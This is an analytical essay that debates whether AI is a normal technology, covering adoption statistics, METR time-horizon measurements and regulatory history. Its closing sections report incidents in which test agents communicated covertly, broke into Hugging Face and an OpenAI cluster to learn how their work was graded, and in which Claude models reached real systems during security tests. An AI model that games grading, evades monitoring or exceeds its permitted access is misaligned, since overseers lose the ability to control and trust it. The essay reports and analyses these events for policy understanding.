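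One objection to the economic argument is that competition will weaken those barriers. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests that companies and governments will gamble on AI because so much money and military power may be at stake, and finds the essay weak on the rivalry between the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, both countries set up special zones exempt from many of the usual rules. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI system might also help with its own adoption by rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits are legal or organisational, and that a more capable model can't overcome them by itself. This is persuasive for hospitals and courts, which can't easily change their own rules, but less so for a new company with no established practices to change.

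A different weakness of the safety argument is that AI may not remain a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent. Kapoor and Narayanan have been sceptical of dramatic claims about what agents can do alone. When Google said in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied existing code. But the five accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help. An employee who only approves the result may struggle to judge weeks of work that nobody watched.

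Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on institutions that work. They expect courts, regulators and professional bodies to catch many of the harms that developers don't prevent. American doctors who misuse AI can face malpractice suits, but patients in a country with slow courts and a weak medical regulator have much less protection, even if the chatbot is the same.

They come closest to naming a condition under which they would be wrong when they discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. They don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove outside limits on building and using powerful AI by improving its own design. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes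 more likely if anyone achieves it.

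## The case that AI differs in kind

People who hold the difference-in-kind view mostly accept that electricity and the railway took decades to change society, but they doubt that this history is a good guide to AI. Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on cyber technology policy at the University of Oxford, thinks comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution gives people a false sense of security, because they feel they already know how to deal with AI. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* lists her reasons as AI's speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability.

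Most of these differences are matters of degree. Railways were also faster and larger than earlier forms of transport, and governments struggled to hold their owners to account. The case for a difference in kind rests on five other claims: AI chooses actions, it replaces judgement, it can help build its successor, people can copy it instantly, and its makers don't fully understand it.

### Choosing actions

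The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent, not a tool. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an interview for the newspaper *El País*, he says that even a very dangerous tool doesn't make decisions. A knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill somebody, but a drone with AI could decide which building to hit. He says AI can also invent, and gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google system that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by finding a new way to play.

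A land mine also explodes without a person deciding at that moment, but its designer chose the condition that sets it off. Companies are a better counterexample. A company can own property, sign contracts and pursue a goal for longer than any of its staff live, using methods its founders never imagined. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. It ended up ruling much of India, partly through wars that its directors in London had not wanted, and Parliament spent decades trying to control it before taking over in 1858.

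But a company can act only through people, who may refuse an order, leak a document or go to prison. An agent that could act without people would be new. For now the law limits what such an agent could do. Infobae's *la IA puede escribir las cartas de amor más tiernas del mundo* (2026) reports Harari's point that an AI system can't hold a bank account because it is not a legal person. He wants governments to keep it that way for the time being, and is concerned that Argentina has authorised companies run by non-human entities. An AI system running such a company would have its legal powers without employees who could object.

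This difference therefore still holds, but it is narrower than Harari claims. AlphaGo chose its moves in a game that people had chosen for it. An AI agent likewise chooses steps towards a goal that somebody gave it, and how much it does before a person checks its work is a matter of degree.

### Replacing judgement

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns about advanced AI. He told Canadian members of parliament, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that a system able to do the kind of thinking people do "could automate the process of automation", and that this makes it different in kind. When factories bought electric motors, they still needed engineers to work out how to rearrange the machines, and workers who lost their jobs to a machine could look for work that no machine could do. If an AI system could do both the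 engineers' work and the jobs displaced workers turned to next, people might no longer be needed for either.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar argument about jobs. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* (Ojha) summarises his view that AI is a "general labor substitute", because the new jobs that would normally appear involve the same mental work that AI is good at. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, replies to such fears by pointing to agriculture, electricity and the internet, after which the economy created new jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answers that AI is moving faster than all of these and so puts more strain on the system, which is a claim about degree rather than kind.

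Machines have been taking over mental work for a long time. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) takes its title from Steve Jobs's description of computers as tools that multiply what a mind can do. A spreadsheet does in a second what used to take a clerk a day, though someone still has to decide what to calculate. Some programs replace human decisions too. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 ways organisations use statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime, to make decisions about people. Most of these uses rely on decades-old formulas.

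Each of those formulas made only one kind of decision, and an organisation had to build or buy it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes how a hospital would get a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital's medical director would sit through long meetings, pay millions of dollars and send doctors for training. By contrast, many doctors started typing treatment plans into ChatGPT and asking it to check for problems, often without involving their hospitals.

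AI is therefore much more general than earlier machines for making judgements, but generality comes in degrees. Bourgon's claim would become true when AI could take over new kinds of work as quickly as people invented them. Until then, if AI automates a lawyer's research, the lawyer can still spend more time with clients or in court.

### Building a successor

In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, published in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked his audience to imagine a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself without any outside technology. He said that this class of technology had never existed, and that AI could reach the equivalent within two years by developing its own successor. Later in the lecture, he predicted that AI systems would be able to design their successors by themselves in December 2028.

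The nearest precedent is the machine tool. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut metal screws very accurately. Each lathe used a long screw to guide its cutting tool, so a more accurate screw made a better lathe, which could cut more accurate screws. Machine tools later made most of the parts for other machine tools. They improved greatly over the following century, but the process never accelerated out of control, because a person had to notice each error, think of a remedy and build the next machine.

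Clark's condition that the printer needs no outside technology rules out Maudslay's lathe, but it also rules out AI. A new AI model needs a great deal of electricity and chips made in some of the most complicated factories in the world. AI could perhaps take over designing its successor while people still supplied nearly everything physical.

Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement between 2027 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so its role in development will probably grow gradually. Alexander's group agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

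The key factor is how long each round of improvement takes compared with the last. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to build. If every later one also takes twelve months, there will be five new generations in five years. If each takes half as long as the one before, the fifth will arrive after about 23 months, and all later ones will arrive before month 24. If each takes twice as long because the easy improvements come first, the fifth alone will take 16 years. Limits on chip production and electricity would stop the halving well before the intervals became absurdly short, but even a few halvings would leave governments very little time to respond.

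We can't predict from machine tools which of these patterns AI will follow, because no lathe did the machinist's thinking. AI now helps its developers work faster, which makes it closer to Maudslay's lathe, but it would differ in kind if it designed its own successor without people.

### Copying a skilled worker

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reasons that the computers used to train a powerful model could therefore run millions of copies, each working independently at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI Futures Project similarly warns of minds as capable as the brightest people and "mass-produceable at will".

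Easy copying is not new. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari responds to comparisons with the printing press by arguing that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. Software is a harder case for his argument, because copying a program copies an ability as well as a text. Anyone can install a chess program that plays better than the world champion. Millions of copies can also share a flaw, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

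AI widens the range of abilities that people can copy. A government that wants a thousand more codebreakers has to find a thousand suitable people and train them. If an AI model could do the job, the government would need only enough chips and electricity to run a thousand copies. Chips and electricity would still limit the number of copies, and Amodei accepts that the copies might have to wait for the physical world to respond. For example, a thousand AI chemists could still have to share one laboratory.

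AI differs from other software in degree in this respect, but it differs much more from people. Institutions have always been able to assume that expertise takes years to reproduce.

### Makers who don't fully understand it

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls developers' lack of understanding of their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. The developers of a generative AI model choose its general design, data and training method, but its inner workings form during training, as billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Amodei argues that developers therefore struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

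As a statement about history, this is wrong or at least too strong. Newcomen's engine had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and breeding resembles AI development, in which developers grow their models more than they build them. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

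Still, not knowing how a technology works is more dangerous with AI than with aspirin. A drug or an engine does only a few things, so people can learn most of what they need to know by trying it. A general AI system can do so many things that tests cover only a small part of them. It might also behave differently during tests. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a man whether he is a terrorist. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made its diesel cars cut their emissions properly only during official tests. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

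This difference could also shrink. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, in one of its medium-sized models. They can also follow some chains of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the pattern for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps produce the answer, Austin. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. In 2025 he expected that researchers would be able to diagnose most problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI would arrive first.

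### An argument about future systems

Several of the five differences are much larger in the AI systems that people forecast than in the ones they use.

| Claimed difference | In systems people use now | In forecast systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions | Chooses steps towards goals that people set | Runs organisations with little or no human direction |
| Replaces judgement | Does part of the work in many jobs | Does almost any mental work, including new kinds |
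| Builds its successor | Helps developers, who direct and check the work | Designs the next system without them |
| Copied at once | Many copies run at once, with uneven abilities | Millions of copies, each as able as an expert |
| Not fully understood | Already true | True of far more powerful systems, unless research catches up |

People who argue that AI differs in kind often acknowledge that their case depends on uncertain predictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if its exponential progress continues, "which is not certain". Clark says only that developers "might soon" build a system able to develop its own successor. ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) concludes that current frameworks for responsible innovation may be unable to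 steer AI, but only if the world turns out as *AI 2027* describes.

A government may have good reason to prepare for something that might not happen. Alexander and his colleagues compare the debate about AI to one about Covid-19 in early March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who expected a pandemic because cases were multiplying, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes are rare. The growthers were right, and waiting for certainty would have wasted valuable time. The AI Futures Project's writers admit that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Bourgon likewise conceded to the Canadian parliamentarians that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong about their effects, but said that those who feared nuclear weapons were not.

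The comparison with Covid is fair as a lesson about uncertainty, but scientists in 2020 had studied earlier pandemics and knew how infections multiply. Nobody has yet seen a technology design its own successors. The forecasts are therefore a good reason to take precautions that would be useful or cheap even if the forecasts turned out wrong, such as hiring officials who understand AI, but a weaker reason to grant sweeping emergency powers.

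### What the rival authors accept

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and wrote the first draft.

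Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. All six contributors agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys it within the next decade.

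The second point is partly true by definition, because a system that matches the best people at adapting will also be better than most people at moving to new work. But it provides a clearer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view than their earlier remarks on recursive self-improvement. They think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, since it would have to learn from long experience of the real world. They accept that if it arrives within a decade anyway, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think it more likely than not that it will arrive by then. At the time of the statement, their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, each later than in April.

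The six expected AI to do extremely well on tests while failing at ordinary tasks. None of them would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also wrote that AI could not work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. That already looks doubtful after Google's May 2026 experiment, in which agents worked on an operating system for a very long time. The line between normal AI and strong AGI may be less clear than the statement suggests.

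They agree on a good deal of policy. Developers have not solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Governments should protect whistleblowers, employ enough experts to follow the technology, and require companies to be open about their safety measures. All six think it would be dangerous for a company to improve AI very rapidly in secret.

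On security and government, the two sides still part on five points:

1. Time. The normal-technology view is that organisations and laws will slow AI's effects enough for institutions to adapt. Alexander and his colleagues think the most aggressive users will set the pace, above all AI companies, politicians and armed forces.
2. Autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool that people can control through permissions and monitoring, while the authors of *AI 2027* expect such controls to fail as AI becomes much more capable than people.
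3. Misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience and reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain a capability. The AI Futures Project favours some limits, such as rules for companies and treaties between countries.
4. Dependence on people. States have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers who could refuse to cooperate, and the two sides differ on how much of that work AI could take over.
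5. Regulation. If AI is normal, governments can extend the kinds of rules they wrote for railways and cars. If it isn't, they may need to act before they have accidents to learn from.

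## Whether AI leaves institutions less time to adapt

Governments took decades to make railways and cars reasonably safe, and many people died in the meantime. If they have less time to adapt to AI, they can't count on learning from accidents in the same way. How much time they have depends on how long institutions take to respond and how much AI changes while they do.

### How long earlier responses took

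| | First public use | First major harm | First dedicated regulator | First rules shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1843 | No clear date | 1865 | 1865 |
| Railway | 1830 | 1842 | 1840 | 1889 |
| Automobile | 1888 | 1903 | 1966 | 1935 |
| AI | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 | None yet |

All of these dates involve judgement, and different choices would sometimes change the result a lot.

The telegraph line from Paddington, in London, to Slough began taking messages from the public in 1843. The telegraph had no obvious first disaster. One candidate is the Blanc brothers' bond fraud, which France answered with a ban three years after the fraud began, but that was before the public could use any telegraph. The table lists the International Telegraph Union as the regulator. Its common rules worked almost from the start, although it had no power over private companies. In the United States,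 Congress put telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission only in 1910, 66 years after Morse's first line.

Steam trains began carrying passengers between Liverpool and Manchester in September 1830, and on the opening day a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a member of Parliament. Instead of his death, the table uses the derailment and fire near Versailles in May 1842, which killed more than 50 people, because horse-drawn coaches had never caused a disaster on that scale. Britain already had railway inspectors by then, but for decades they could do little more than investigate and advise. In 1889, after a crash at Armagh killed about 80 people, Parliament required automatic brakes on passenger trains and signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart. Serious collisions became much rarer. Regulation would look slower if the table used American dates, since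 Massachusetts created its railroad commission in 1869, two years before the Revere crash, and Congress didn't create a federal one until 1887.

Karl Benz sold his first cars in 1888. Cars mostly killed people one or two at a time, so the first major harm could be dated to almost any year after that. The table uses the Paris to Madrid race of May 1903, in which crashes killed at least eight people before the French government stopped it. Britain had an effective rule in 1935, a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit, three decades before the United States had a federal agency for car safety. That was 47 years after Benz's first sales, but 27 years after 1908, when Ford's Model T began to make cars affordable for ordinary buyers.

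For AI, the table starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated likenesses of senior staff on a video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about 25 million dollars. The European Union set up its AI Office the same year. But American banks were already using neural networks, the type of program behind ChatGPT, to read cheques in the 1990s, and a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. If the count starts with the cheques, governments have had about thirty years to adapt and look slow.

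Governments look quick if we count from ChatGPT's release. The AI Office came within two years, compared with 10 years for the first railway regulator in the table, 22 for the telegraph and 78 for the car. That is only mildly reassuring, because Britain had railway inspectors for 49 years before it adopted the rules of 1889. Rules that worked took between 22 and 59 years to arrive, and no AI rule yet has a record like the 1935 speed limit's. If AI changes slowly, waiting another decade or two for rules that work may be acceptable.

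### Many users, few hours

People who call AI fast may be referring to how quickly its abilities improve, how quickly it gains users, or how quickly people come to rely on it for much of their work. These speeds can differ greatly.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the slower growth of Netflix, Instagram and other services. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects that Netflix required a subscription and that Instagram was of little use until other people had joined. The game Pokémon Go grew at least as fast as ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, once it had run out of curious early adopters. But the slowdown didn't last. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that 800 million people were using it every week.

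Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Large firms are more likely to use it, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the weighted share at 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, compared with 18 percent unweighted.

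Earlier figures from the same survey are lower, partly because the question changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements therefore now counts as a user.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers, which depend on the period the question covers. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes a Gallup poll from February 2026 in which half of employees used AI at work at some point in the year and 28 percent used it daily or weekly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a quarterly survey by economists that also asks about hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous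 week. Workers used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours, and it saved 2.2 percent of hours.

Many workers can use AI even though it assists only a small share of total work hours. In an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, about 39 would use AI in a given week at the national rate. It would assist 252 of the office's 4,000 hours, or about 6 percent, and each user would average nearly six and a half assisted hours. The time saved would be 88 hours, roughly the work of two people.

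In late 2024 the survey found that 28.2 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week and that it assisted 4.1 percent of all work hours. AI therefore assisted the average user for about 14.5 percent of their working hours then and about 16 percent in 2026, so most of the growth came from additional users. These figures are rough because workers estimate their own use within broad ranges, such as more than four hours a day, and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that fit their answers. The survey also can't count the hours an AI agent works unattended.

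AI use is also uneven within occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although forecasts based on the content of their jobs suggested 61 percent. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably explain much of the gap. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so newer users will probably use it for more of theirs as they gain experience.

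In long-run data, AI's spread looks fast but not completely out of line with that of earlier technologies. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but adopted newer ones sooner. Chatbots reached most countries within months, which continues that trend. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

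### Measuring what AI can do

The best-known measure of growth in AI's abilities comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,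 failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people whose times METR uses are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

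The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

The highest horizon estimates are the least reliable because METR ran short of hard tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or longer. If a model completes most of these long tasks, the test can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

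The human times are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting them might lower the 50 percent horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, and it could not rule out a cut of 60 percent. Even a 60 percent cut would undo only about one and a third doublings. If the four-month trend is right, AI would then reach any given level about five months later than the uncorrected figures suggest. An error in the doubling time matters far more for a government planning years ahead.

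It also matters whether the tasks resemble real work. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen than for software tasks. One advanced model had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. On METR's tests, the best model of early 2026 completed tasks about four hours long 80 percent of the time. For real research tasks, Naam puts the equivalent length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Company staff know their projects well, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors much longer. Naam accepts that this could explain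 a gap of up to ten times, but the gap he finds is larger and growing.

METR has tried to address both problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents new measurements. Newsroom America reports that these included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. A program can check whether code runs, which makes coding easy to practise in training, but nobody can score a research plan that way, and much government work is closer to planning research than to coding.

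### Fifteen doublings

Suppose a regulator takes five years to draft, consult on and enforce a major rule, and METR's horizon keeps doubling every four months. The horizon would double 15 times in those five years, growing by a factor of 32,768. If AI models could do one-hour tasks when the regulator began, by the end they could do tasks that would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

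With a doubling time of seven months, the same five years contain between eight and nine doublings, and by the end the model could do a task of about 380 hours, or nine and a half working weeks. The two results differ by a factor of more than 80, although both doubling times come from the same series of measurements. Neither result is a forecast. Few people have done a 16-year task alone, and the trend could slow long before models reach tasks of that length if companies ran short of chips, electricity or suitable training data.

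The calculation does show that some kinds of rule go out of date quickly. A rule that lists what dangerous systems can do, or exempts systems below a fixed test score, could be out of date before it takes effect. A rule that a bank employee must sign each large payment doesn't depend on what the AI can do, though a more capable system might become better at deceiving the employee. Similarly, Britain didn't have to change its speed limit each time carmakers built a faster engine.

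The calculation is much less useful for predicting harm, which does not grow in proportion to the time horizon. The Arup fraud required a convincing video, not a long chain of unsupervised work, so doubling a model's time horizon would not have doubled the amount stolen. Some other crimes may be impossible until a model can complete every step, then suddenly become easy. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well their targets protect themselves. It can grow more slowly than the use of a technology, as it did on American roads, where deaths per mile fell even as traffic grew.

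Institutions don't always need five years either. Congress passed its car safety law only six months after Ralph Nader got the Senate's attention, though the delay before that had lasted half a century.

### Who has to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors too many false alarms. Hospitals now have good reason to test such programs carefully before relying on them.

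Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that this evidence concerns the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. They cite a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers with an American Medical Association survey. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but this included dictation software. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

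The surveys disagree partly because "clinical decisions" can mean anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment. The figures on working hours support Narayanan and Kapoor, since people still did most work in 2026 without AI. Alexander's group replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, because Amazon is important even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. They also point out that the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 resembled what four popular chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied using AI, and the resemblance doesn't prove that it did. But an official could settle a policy that affects millions of people in one short session with a chatbot, and that session would add almost nothing to the hours counted in a survey.

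People also disagree about which earlier technology to compare with AI. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor say this comparison ignores how expensive computers were and how little most people used AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, and that they spread within years, not decades. It accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly but says the slowness is a feature of institutions, not of AI.

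On the question of time, though, slow institutions are the problem. A bank that takes five years to reorganise around AI delays better service for its customers and also goes without AI that could detect fraud. Fraudsters have no such delay, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, and they can tolerate unreliable tools. A payroll department can't use a system that fails half the time, but someone who sends ten thousand fraudulent messages can do very well if only a few work. Banks and police forces therefore have less time to adapt than hospitals, even if they can all use the same AI system.

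AI developers don't have to wait for other organizations to adopt AI either, since their own staff know how to use it and few regulations restrict how they use it in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's August to October 2026 investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist its researchers. In informal polls, some employees thought AI let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

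Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The Interstate Commerce Commission faced a similar problem until Congress and the courts gave it the power to see the railways' private accounts.

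## Whether AI acts and advances without people

People who say that AI acts on its own claim that AI systems take consequential actions that nobody ordered and that the people responsible would have forbidden. This goes beyond running unattended, as a thermostat does when it heats an empty house to the temperature its owner chose. A related claim is that AI systems increasingly develop their own successors, while people do less of the work and make fewer of the decisions. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent that breaks into a company's computers may be poor at AI research, and a system that designs better AI may never exceed its instructions.

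### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company had called in law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, so that it would know what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. ExploitGym's developers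 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the records of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

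They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The attacking agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took login credentials and some private data. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that apparently concerned ExploitGym or a similar test.

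The investigators found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how their work would be marked. Fortune (2026) had reported at the end of July that they were looking for answers to the test, but within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They attacked because they believed that the program marking their work would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

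Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. Investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full control of a research cluster, and a security alert led staff to start shutting down the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents crashed a shared server by overloading it. The managers who dealt with the crash didn't understand why the messages mattered and restarted the tests once staff had rebuilt the server.

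OpenAI has monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but it had not applied them to these tests. The company now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after learning what to look for.

### Practice targets that were real

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. In each incident, a version of Anthropic's model Claude had to find hidden data in a practice target and was told that the exercise was simulated and had no internet connection. The test environments were in fact connected to the internet, and the models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed mistakes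 in the setup of the environments, which were provided by third parties.

The earliest incident happened in April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic started its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of them had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but real break-ins still went undiscovered for three months.

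These incidents look much more like ordinary accidents than OpenAI's does. The models did what Anthropic had asked, like a soldier who fires live rounds because his officer told him they were blanks. But Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models behaved differently once they had evidence that the targets were real. The faulty setup explains how each model got in, but it can't explain why they then behaved differently.

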